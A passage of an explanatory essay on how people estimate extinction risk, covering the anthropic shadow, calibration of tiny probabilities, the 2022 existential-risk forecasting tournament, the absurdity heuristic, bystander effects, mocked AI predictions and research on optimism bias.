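Their main example is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary planets. Each planet has a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a given million years, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and the inhabitants survive on about 50 of the other 500. Geologists on the 550 planets that are still inhabited will find evidence of an eruption on only 50 of them, or one in 11. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, was 5.5 times as high.

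The deadlier the event, the more the historical record understates its risk. If no one can survive an event, no planet that still has inhabitants will have one in its history, however high the risk. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for such events we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Ćirković and colleagues applied this to the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had worried that a collider might set off a disaster that destroyed the Earth. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for about 4.5 billion years, and the Earth was still here. Ćirković and colleagues objected that anyone who checks will find their own planet intact, however often planets are destroyed. They preferred an argument based on the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets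 that formed early, before a disaster could stop them from forming. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that the chance of such a disaster is less than one in a billion per year.

The anthropic shadow is mostly a problem for estimates based on the Earth's geological record, such as those for asteroids and supervolcanoes. It has little bearing on estimates of AI risk, which can't be based on that record.

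Thomas thinks the shadow is an illusion, because what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't have had different evidence. Thomas compares the argument for the shadow to a familiar story about a woman who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She can catch only big fish, so her catch is no evidence about small ones. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she couldn't have caught one. Thomas argues that our long survival is likewise evidence that the risk is low, because it would be surprising if the risk were high but not if it were low.

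The planet example goes from a known risk to what survivors will find. Survivors have to do the reverse and infer the risk from what they find. Suppose the people of one planet look back over 11 periods of a million years each and find a single eruption. They wonder whether the chance of an eruption is one in 11 per period, as their record suggests, or one in two.

Among planets that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance of an eruption is one in two than if it is one in 11. Ćirković and colleagues noticed this effect. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is one in 11 (39%, compared with 0.14%). Together, these two comparisons favour one in 11 by about 72 to 1, so the people can trust their record. Thomas describes the mistake of leaving out the fact of survival as a form of base-rate neglect.

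Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth. Her existence doesn't depend on the Earth's volcanoes, so she can clearly treat our long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. An Earthling who has read the same records seems to have no reason to disagree with her.

This argument relies on a disputed premise. Some philosophers ask what a person should believe before knowing which person in the world they are. Some answers imply that the number of people who ever live affects the probability of ordinary events, even coin tosses. Thomas thinks we should trust ordinary reasoning about chance rather than make it depend on such a strange starting point, but acknowledges that others will disagree.

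The dispute makes little difference to the limits on the natural extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the anthropic shadow could distort their results. In their simplest model, in which humans could have developed science at any time by a lucky step, the limits rose by less than a factor of two. If extinction rates were very high, the few lucky species that developed science would have done so quickly, so humanity's long past is evidence against very high rates.

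The record is worthless only if science takes about 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of developing sooner. They find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago. In Thomas's view, the original limits need no correction.

### Confidence in very small probabilities

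Even without a usable record, people still give probabilities, sometimes tiny ones, such as a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone. Research on calibration is a reason to distrust such numbers. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely turn out true 90% of the time.

In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied answers that people were almost certain about. Scott Plous describes the experiments in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. When people said they were 100% sure, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time. The experimenters suspected that people had misunderstood probabilities, so they ran another experiment using odds. Participants compared pairs of causes of death, as in the Oregon experiments, and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or longer, which imply at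 most one error in a million answers, they were wrong about one time in ten.

Both experiments used general knowledge, which seems to produce more overconfidence than many other subjects. Weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players show little or none in their own fields. They find out quickly and repeatedly whether they were right, which nobody who forecasts extinction can do.

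Assigning a tiny probability to an event isn't always overconfident. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten million can be very sure of losing, because the number of tickets is known. An estimate of the risk from AI has to come from an argument, and the argument might be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about particle colliders in 2010. A safety argument might put the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument contains a mistake, and a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is a thousand times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

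None of this makes extinction 10% likely. Someone who gave every doomsday prediction a 10% chance would soon have given it to dozens that failed. The calibration evidence counts just as much against being 99.9% sure that AI will kill everyone.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

One response to overconfidence is to ask people with a good forecasting record. Superforecasters have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought them together with experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It had 169 participants and ran from June to October, ending just before the release of ChatGPT.

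A few months before the tournament, some of the researchers involved pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that the method was a poor fit for existential risk, because forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right and earlier events to test them on are hard to find. The tournament therefore rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

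The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports the main results. In the table, "catastrophe" means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The last column shows the median for AI experts in the first row and for superforecasters in the second.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
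|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 0.38% |

Even the superforecasters' 1% is about ten times the 0.1% per century that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a likely upper limit for natural causes. Both groups evidently thought most of the danger comes from people.

The organisers paid the two groups to try to persuade each other, but few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, since four months of shared arguments should have brought them closer. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on a subject where no result would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with that explanation, the participants most worried about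 AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. This could reflect a shared cause, such as a belief that governments handle danger badly. Or some people may simply be more pessimistic than others, in which case the AI forecasts contain less information about AI than they seem to.

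The experts were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 6% figure therefore may not reflect the view of experts in general. The format of a question can also shift the public's answers far more than any argument shifted these participants' answers.

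The Forecasting Research Institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. This time the institute had the two groups look together for the events before 2030 that would change their minds most, which gives them something to check well before 2100.

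### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome on each of four measures.

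| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but still not well. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group consistently underestimated new technology, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

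Forecasting Research Institute researchers then found no significant correlation, for any of the long-term risks, between participants' short-run accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. On this evidence, short-run accuracy is no reason to prefer one side's extinction forecasts.

The test was limited. Most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, or another that current trends would continue. Participants could therefore score well by expecting nothing unusual, which is usually a good habit but does not help them spot the rare case where something unprecedented happens.

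### Does accuracy about AI progress carry over to extinction?

Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% may doubt that very powerful AI will arrive by 2100, or may expect it to arrive but think that humans will survive it. The Olympiad result is evidence against the first reason but has almost no bearing on the second.

A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much as if it could. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among about 20 AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from about nine to six, though the small number of experts makes these ratios rough. Different expectations about the pace of AI therefore explain some of the disagreement, but most of it remains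 when both groups assume the same progress.

Experts' and superforecasters' expectations about the pace have since moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey of a newer panel in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

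Superforecasters on this panel no longer seem more sceptical about AI progress than the experts. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours, with an 80% success rate. One model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

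The institute's 2026 report includes no forecasts of extinction, so it can't show whether superforecasters have become more worried as their timelines have shortened. If they kept their 2022 view of what happens once powerful AI exists, their extinction estimates should have risen, though probably to around 1%, still below the experts' 6%. For their estimates to rise much further, they would have to change their minds about whether people could control such systems or whether the systems could kill everyone, and scores on mathematics tests provide very little evidence about either.

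## Is it a mistake to dismiss a prediction because it sounds absurd?

Unlike tournament forecasters, most people never estimate the probability of extinction, and some dismiss the idea that AI could kill everyone because it sounds like a film. Yudkowsky called this kind of dismissal the absurdity heuristic in two blog posts in September 2007.

### Yudkowsky's argument from history

In the first post, *Stranger Than History*, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine living in 1901 and choosing between two lists of strange statements, one invented and one true. In the invented list, people who paint themselves a certain colour fall upwards, and future generations think it evil to jail thieves instead of spanking them. In the true list, nothing can travel faster than about 671 million miles an hour, and future generations think it evil to bar someone from the US presidency for being black. Most people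 in 1901 would have had trouble telling which list was true.

In the second post, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky explained that a claim sounds absurd when it doesn't resemble what people know, much as Linda didn't resemble a bank teller. Absurdity is usually a good reason to reject a claim, such as the claim that an egg will unscramble itself. But it reflects how unfamiliar something is, and unfamiliar things are sometimes likely. People may know a physical law that settles the matter, as with a helium balloon, which rises although most objects fall. They may have statistics that contradict their first impression. Or the subject may change so much that present appearances are no guide, which Yudkowsky thought was true of any forecast fifty years ahead.

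One of his examples is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, whom US prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that radio would soon carry a voice across the Atlantic. Engineers managed it in 1915.

Yudkowsky concluded that over the last few centuries, the heuristic of dismissing predictions that sound absurd had done "worse than maximum entropy", meaning that people would have done better to say "I don't know" and treat every possibility as equally likely.

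Readers objected that Yudkowsky had picked his examples from the absurd things that came true. One wrote that most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly. Another pointed out that the speed limit was less absurd to specialists, because the physicist George FitzGerald had proposed in 1889 that moving objects contract. Yudkowsky agreed that specialists often foresee such things. He concluded that "surface absurdity counts for nothing" and that only deep technical study can settle whether a future event is possible.

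Dismissing absurd-sounding predictions can be a smaller mistake than giving them even odds. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one comes true. We can score forecasters by multiplying together the probabilities they gave to what happened. Someone who gave each prediction a 1% chance scores 0.9% (0.99⁹ × 0.01). Someone who gave each a 10% chance, which was the true rate, scores 3.9%. Someone who said "I don't know" and gave each a 50% chance scores only 0.1%. The forecaster who gave 1% was overconfident but still scored nine times higher than the one who gave 50%. Sticking to 1% scores worse than sticking to 50% only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding predictions come true. However, a forecaster who gives them no chance at all scores zero if even one comes true.

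The present can also look absurd from the past even if dismissing absurd predictions is usually right. If people in 1901 had considered 1,000 bizarre ideas that each had a 1% chance of coming true, about ten would have come true. Those ten would now be part of ordinary life, and we would have forgotten the other 990.

No published experiment seems to have tested the absurdity heuristic under that name. LessWrong's *Absurdity heuristic*, a reference page on the forum that Yudkowsky founded, gives a definition and a list of essays. But psychologists have tested some closely related habits.

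### Unbelievable conclusions

The bias closest to dismissing a prediction because it sounds absurd is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 students short passages in the style of news articles. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and say whether a conclusion followed. For example, if no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, but its conclusion is hard to believe. The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of argument.

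| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

More than half of the students rejected a valid argument when they didn't believe its conclusion, and nearly all the students accepted an invalid argument when they believed its conclusion. So someone who already expects AI to end in disaster will probably accept bad arguments for that view too readily.

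The effect has held up, though its interpretation has changed. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies with 993 participants. People were more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the argument was valid, but believability didn't generally make them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. People who find extinction absurd may therefore still notice that one argument for it is better than another, even if they reject both.

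People can also favour plausibility over evidence when they make practical choices. In *When and why do people act on flawed science* (2021), participants compared two educational programmes and preferred the more plausible one, even though they rated the study supporting it as more flawed.

These experiments don't show that it is irrational to reject an argument because of its conclusion. The students had to treat the premises as true, but outside the laboratory premises can be wrong, and an unbelievable conclusion is a good reason to suspect that one of them is. Arguments about AI and extinction have several disputed premises, so someone who can't find a mistake may still reasonably think there is one.

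### Events that are hard to imagine

People also tend to think an event more likely after imagining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, with 93 students, those who imagined a college football team having a good season were more likely to predict that it would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

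Having trouble imagining something can make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a made-up illness that was supposedly spreading on campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, reprinted 2012). Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to.

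This is probably the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's suspicion, because an unprecedented catastrophe is hard to picture. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why some climate projections have little influence on what people do, but it is a theoretical framework, not a test. However, repeatedly imagining any scenario may make it seem more plausible. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), 22 people rated the plausibility of events they had imagined often at 2.93 on average, compared with 2.60 for events they had imagined less often. People who work on AI catastrophe have imagined it many times, which may make it seem more plausible to them.

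### Disaster warnings

A real warning can also seem too strange to believe. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed 278 families who had left their homes before a flood in Denver in 1965, and found that most had reacted to the first warning with disbelief. Most later research on warnings has found that people rarely panic. They carry on as normal for a while, and check with neighbours or the news before they act.

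Some writers call this normalcy bias. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, applies the idea to AI in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* and says about 80% of people show the bias in disasters. That figure circulates in popular articles without a clear study to support it. PauseAI also reports that survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attacks waited an average of six minutes before leaving, and that about 1,000 of them shut down their computers first.

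Delay isn't always due to bias. People in the World Trade Center's south tower on 9/11 heard announcements that the building was safe, so those who stayed at their desks were following official advice. Most alarms are false, and checking with a neighbour does little harm if a flood is hours away. But with AI, people may not know how long they have to check, or what would count as confirmation.

### When is dismissal reasonable?

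Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defended the use of absurdity as a reason for doubt in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022). He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan that included a building as tall as a New York skyscraper and roughly as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether this was absurdity bias. Alexander replied that every argument relies on such judgments somewhere, because everyone has to stop checking at some point. A careful calculation might show that the building would cost ten times its budget, but only if the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. Their past projects could provide evidence that they can't, but only if they aren't hiding some amazing new technology. Alexander's doubts about Neom now look justified, since by 2024 officials reportedly expected to finish only 2.4 of the planned 170 kilometres by 2030.

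Few bizarre predictions come true, but evidence can raise the odds that a particular one will. Suppose that one in 1,000 such predictions is true, and that specialists test each one by looking for serious flaws in the case for it. They find none for 90% of true predictions and 3% of false ones. Among 100,000 predictions, 90 of the 100 true ones will pass, along with 2,997 of the 99,900 false ones. A prediction that passes therefore has only a 3% chance of being true, so it is still right to doubt it. If it passes a second, independent test of the same strength, its chance rises to 47%, and after a third it is 96%.

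Dismissing a prediction becomes a mistake when someone refuses to look at a second test of it because it sounded absurd before the first. The tests must be independent, however. If ten experts were all persuaded by the same essay, their agreement is little more evidence than the opinion of one.

Ignoring a 3% chance can also be a mistake, depending on what is at stake. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe, argues that the standard for dismissing such fears should be "exceedingly high" because the consequences of being wrong are so serious. It adds that leading scientists, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, are among those raising them. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen puts the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his case, extraordinary claims require extraordinary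 proof, and he takes for granted that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim.

That unstated premise matters most. If "extraordinary" only means strange, it doesn't tell us much about how likely the claim is. If it means improbable, Andreessen needs a base rate, and the reference classes for AI give very different ones. High stakes alone can't settle the matter either, since every doomsday preacher can point to them and no government could investigate every prophecy.

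Alexander's most useful suggestion is to ask why a claim has come to our attention. The Saudi government's announcement of an impossible building was easy to explain: the ruler was a megalomaniac and people were afraid to object. Critics of AI risk offer similar explanations, such as that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, but this doesn't easily explain why academics with nothing to sell also warn of the danger. Alexander admitted he disliked this method, because people can explain away almost any opponent by guessing at their motives.

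### Fear of ridicule

People rarely judge strange claims alone. In the smoke experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, 75% of people reported smoke when they were alone, but far fewer did when they sat with two calm actors. In groups of three ordinary participants, someone reported the smoke in only 38% of groups. If each member had been as likely to report it as a person alone, someone would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

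Many of those who stayed put said afterwards that they thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people who are privately unsure reassure one another by looking calm.

The samples were small, with eight groups of three and ten people who sat with actors. Later research supports the bystander effect but suggests it is less dramatic. A 2011 meta-analysis led by Peter Fischer, covering more than 7,700 participants, found that the presence of others reduced helping, with an effect size (d) of about 0.35. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues then studied security footage of 219 public fights and arguments in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in 91% of the time. Someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present.

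A street fight is easy to recognize, however. The danger from AI is ambiguous, as the smoke was, so people are more likely to look to each other to decide whether to worry.

Fear of ridicule can keep the people who know most about a risk from being the first to warn of it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch recalled that as late as 2018, getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of extinction risk from AI was "like pulling teeth", because they feared looking weird. Critch gave this as one reason for cutting an academic post to about a day a week in 2022. PauseAI quotes Jeff Clune, another AI researcher, as saying that admitting to being worried was "almost dangerous from a career perspective". When a reporter raised the subject at a White House briefing in 2023, people in the room laughed.

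These anecdotes don't show how many researchers kept quiet. But if a fair number did, outsiders who took the silence of experts as a sign of safety were making the same mistake as the people in the waiting room. Speaking up became easier in May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI. Pressure to conform can also silence people who doubt the danger, if everyone else in their laboratory is frightened.

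### AI predictions that people mocked

AI has a long history of predictions that critics laughed at or thought very unlikely. These are some of the best known that included a date.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1965: machines will do any work a man can do within 20 years | Failed |
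| Ray Kurzweil, 1990: a computer will beat the best chess players by 2000 | Came true in 1997 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029 | Partly true in 2025, in five-minute chats |
| Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, about 2001: its own AI will surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Failed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Failed; hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021 |
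| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least a 16% chance that AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |

Of the eight predictions, five missed their dates, two came true on time and one came partly true early. People remember the spectacular hits and misses and forget the rest, so this count doesn't measure how often ridiculed predictions come true.

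The Olympiad forecast was 16%, which means the forecaster thought the event probably wouldn't happen, although Longterm Wiki, an unsigned reference site, lists the forecast as correct. Because the event did happen, 16% was a better forecast than the 8% that Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave in the same exchange, or the superforecasters' 2.3%.

Sceptics have also faced ridicule. One of the five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is that of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s that early successes in AI would not lead to general intelligence. AI researchers mocked him, but progress over the next two decades was much closer to his expectations than to Simon's.

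People who mocked predictions about AI were much better at judging dates than at judging what was possible. Simon and Newell were 30 years too early about chess, but people who thought no machine could ever beat a champion were wrong. In 1988 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, said there was "no way" a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and one did so that same year. This record is a good reason to be suspicious of confident deadlines for superhuman AI and to give very little weight to the feeling that a machine could never do something.

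None of these predictions was about a catastrophe. As PauseAI concedes, everyone who has predicted the end of the world so far has been wrong, and no one would be left to record a correct prediction. AI's success at chess and mathematics makes it less absurd to expect machines that outperform people at most things. But someone can find that believable and still have good reasons to doubt that people would lose control of such machines, or that everyone would then die.

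## Does optimism about personal risks extend to risks that everyone shares?

Someone who finds an AI catastrophe believable may still expect things to turn out well. Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) provides the best-known evidence that people expect too much good luck. Weinstein asked 258 students how likely they were, compared with their classmates, to experience each of 42 events. On average, they rated their chances about 15% higher than their classmates' for good events and 20% lower for bad ones. For example, they thought they were 44% more likely than average to own a home and 58% less likely to develop a drinking problem.

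Weinstein concluded that the students as a group were too optimistic, because a class can't be safer than its own average. Any one student might still have been right, since some people do drink less than their classmates. In a second study, students listed things that affected their own chances. Other students who read these lists became less optimistic, though some optimism remained. Part of the optimism therefore seems to come from forgetting that other people have advantages too.

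The basic pattern has held up in later studies. FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a 2020 replication of a similar 1984 study by Weinstein found the effect again, though it was weaker (d = −0.40) than in the original. FORRT's *Self–other judgments and perceived vulnerability to victimization* records a partial replication of a 1986 study on feelings of invulnerability. Most of the disagreement among researchers is about what the pattern means.

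### How unbiased people can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, a critique that borrows Weinstein's title, showed that people with no bias at all can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 5 of 100 people will catch a disease, and that all 100 somehow know their own future. A researcher asks them to compare their risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The 95 who will escape answer −1, and the 5 who will fall ill answer +3. The mean is:

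(5 × 3 − 95 × 1) / 100 = −0.8

A researcher would normally call this optimism, although nobody made a mistake. For the mean to be zero, the five unlucky people would have to answer +19, but the scale stops at +3. Weinstein's 1980 scale had the same problem because it stopped at five times the average chance, and someone certain to catch this disease has 20 times the average.

A longer scale wouldn't solve the problem completely, because small samples often include none of the few people who will be affected. If 5% of people will catch the disease, 28% of random groups of 25 will include none of them. Everyone in those groups could correctly say that their risk is below average.

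Real people don't know whether they will get the disease, but they do have clues, such as a family history of it. Suppose they think 20% of people get it, when the true figure is 5%. They all take a test that comes back positive for 80% of those who will get it and 20% of those who won't. By the rules of probability, those who test positive should put their own risk at 50%, and those who test negative should put it at about 6%. Only 23% test positive, so the average estimate of personal risk is 16%. This is below the 20% they assign to the average person but more than three times their real average risk, so a comparative measure can show optimism even when people overestimate their own risk.

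Good events can test this explanation. Optimistic people should think that a rare piece of good luck is more likely to happen to them than to others. If the pattern is a statistical artefact, people should think it less likely, because most will correctly expect to miss out. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate 40 events on a scale from −5 to +5. They took most of the events from Weinstein's list but added rarer good ones.

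| Event | Own chances compared with average | How many of 100 students they thought would experience it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | +1.28 | 72 |
| Starting salary above £20,000 | +0.40 | 53 |
| Starting salary above £30,000 | −0.84 | 26 |
| Starting salary above £40,000 | −1.38 | 13 |
| Breaking a bone | +0.38 | 48 |
| Injury in a road accident | +0.41 | 27 |
| Lung cancer | −1.21 | 13 |
| AIDS | −1.75 | 3 |

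The students thought they were less likely than average to get AIDS, but also less likely than average to earn a high salary. Their mean rating was −0.32 across the bad events, which reproduces Weinstein's result, and −0.46 across the good ones, which is pessimism. Their estimates of how common each event was explained 58% of the variation between events, and how much they wanted the event explained nothing further. Harris and colleagues ran four more studies designed to avoid the artefacts and again found no optimism. In two of them, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

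These results don't show that people judge their risks accurately. The students may have thought about their own small chance of a rare event and forgotten that everyone else's chance was small too. That would be a mistake without being wishful thinking, and it would make people pessimistic about rare good luck. We can't use Weinstein's method to determine whether people in general are too optimistic, though particular groups, such as smokers and gamblers, may be.

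### Good news and bad news

In 2011 the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues introduced a test of optimism that doesn't ask people to compare themselves with others. Participants estimated their chance of suffering something bad, such as cancer, saw how often it happens to people like them, and then estimated their chance again. They tended to change their estimates more when the figure was better than they had expected than when it was worse. If people treat extinction the same way, a reassuring report would influence them more than an equally credible warning.

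Punit Shah and colleagues, including Harris and Hahn, objected in 2016 that this method creates false optimism too. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 40% and, because she has no family history of it, puts her own risk at half that, 20%. The experimenters tell her that the average is 30%, and count this as bad news because it is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But it is lower than the average she had assumed, so the news is good, and she should lower her own estimate to about 15%. When Shah's team used good events instead of bad ones, people seemed to learn more from bad news, as would be expected if the method were creating the apparent bias.

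Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, found a flaw in that result. For good events in Shah's experiments, the figures that counted as bad news differed from people's first estimates by an average of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for good news. People had more to correct after bad news, so they changed their estimates more. Marks and Baines made the gaps more even and found optimistic learning for good events as well. However, they tested only 51 participants and showed them invented averages.

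The most recent exchange was about neutral events, for which optimism shouldn't matter. A team that included Harris, Shah and Hahn reported in 2022 that people showed the same lopsided learning even for neutral events. FORRT's *Optimism where there is none* lists one attempt to replicate that finding, a failed one by Neil Garrett and Sharot in 2023. Each camp keeps finding the result it expects, so resting a claim about catastrophic risk on either camp's findings would be unwise.

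### When no one can be luckier than average

Even if Weinstein was right about personal optimism, his measure has no clear use for extinction. A student can believe that drinking problems happen to other people, but extinction kills everyone. A person asked to compare their own chance of dying in it with the average person's should say the two are equal, however likely they think extinction is.

Comparative optimism could still affect how people see catastrophes smaller than extinction. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, most people would survive, and each person could expect to be one of them. Someone might also misunderstand extinction as a disaster that some people survive, and imagine living through it in a remote cabin.

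Wishful thinking about shared events could also make people underestimate the risk of extinction. Elections offer a way to study this, because everyone in a country gets the same winner. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found that in US presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, voters who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected a loss by about four to one. Some of this probably came from hope, but voters may also have overestimated their candidate's support because they spend time with people who vote as they do. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed experiments on wishful thinking in 2007 and found little evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more probable, except in simple tasks such as guessing which card someone will draw.

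People are often pessimistic about their country or the world. In early 2024 the polling company Gallup found that 78% of Americans were satisfied with their personal lives, but only about 20% were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In a 2023 survey by the US Federal Reserve, 72% of adults said they were doing at least okay financially, but only 42% rated their local economy as good or excellent, and only 22% said the same of the national economy.

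This gap doesn't prove that anyone is wrong, because a person can be happily married in a badly governed country. People know their own lives directly but learn about the country mostly from the news, which reports more disasters than quiet improvements.

In a 2009 study, Robert Gifford and colleagues asked 3,232 people in 18 countries about the environment. In 15 of the countries, people were optimistic about their own surroundings and thought present conditions were better near home than further away. But in 17 of the 18, people expected conditions to get worse over the next 25 years, and they did not expect their own area to do better than other places.

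A frightening event can even reverse people's usual belief that they are safer than others. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues found that people in Poland thought they were more likely than others to fall ill from radiation. The same people were still optimistic about more ordinary dangers.

Personal optimism may also do little to stop people acting on a shared danger. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Laura Globig, Bastien Blain and Sharot surveyed more than 1,000 Americans, who tended to think they were at less risk than other people. But the extent to which they took precautions depended more on how much danger they saw to the public than to themselves. The survey relied on people's own reports, and its findings may not apply to an AI system that people can't avoid at all, since they can avoid a virus by staying at home.

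These studies give little reason to think that optimism bias makes the public underestimate the risk of extinction. They don't show that people overestimate it either, because someone can be pessimistic about the economy or the climate without having considered that humanity might end.

### Four biases in people who build AI

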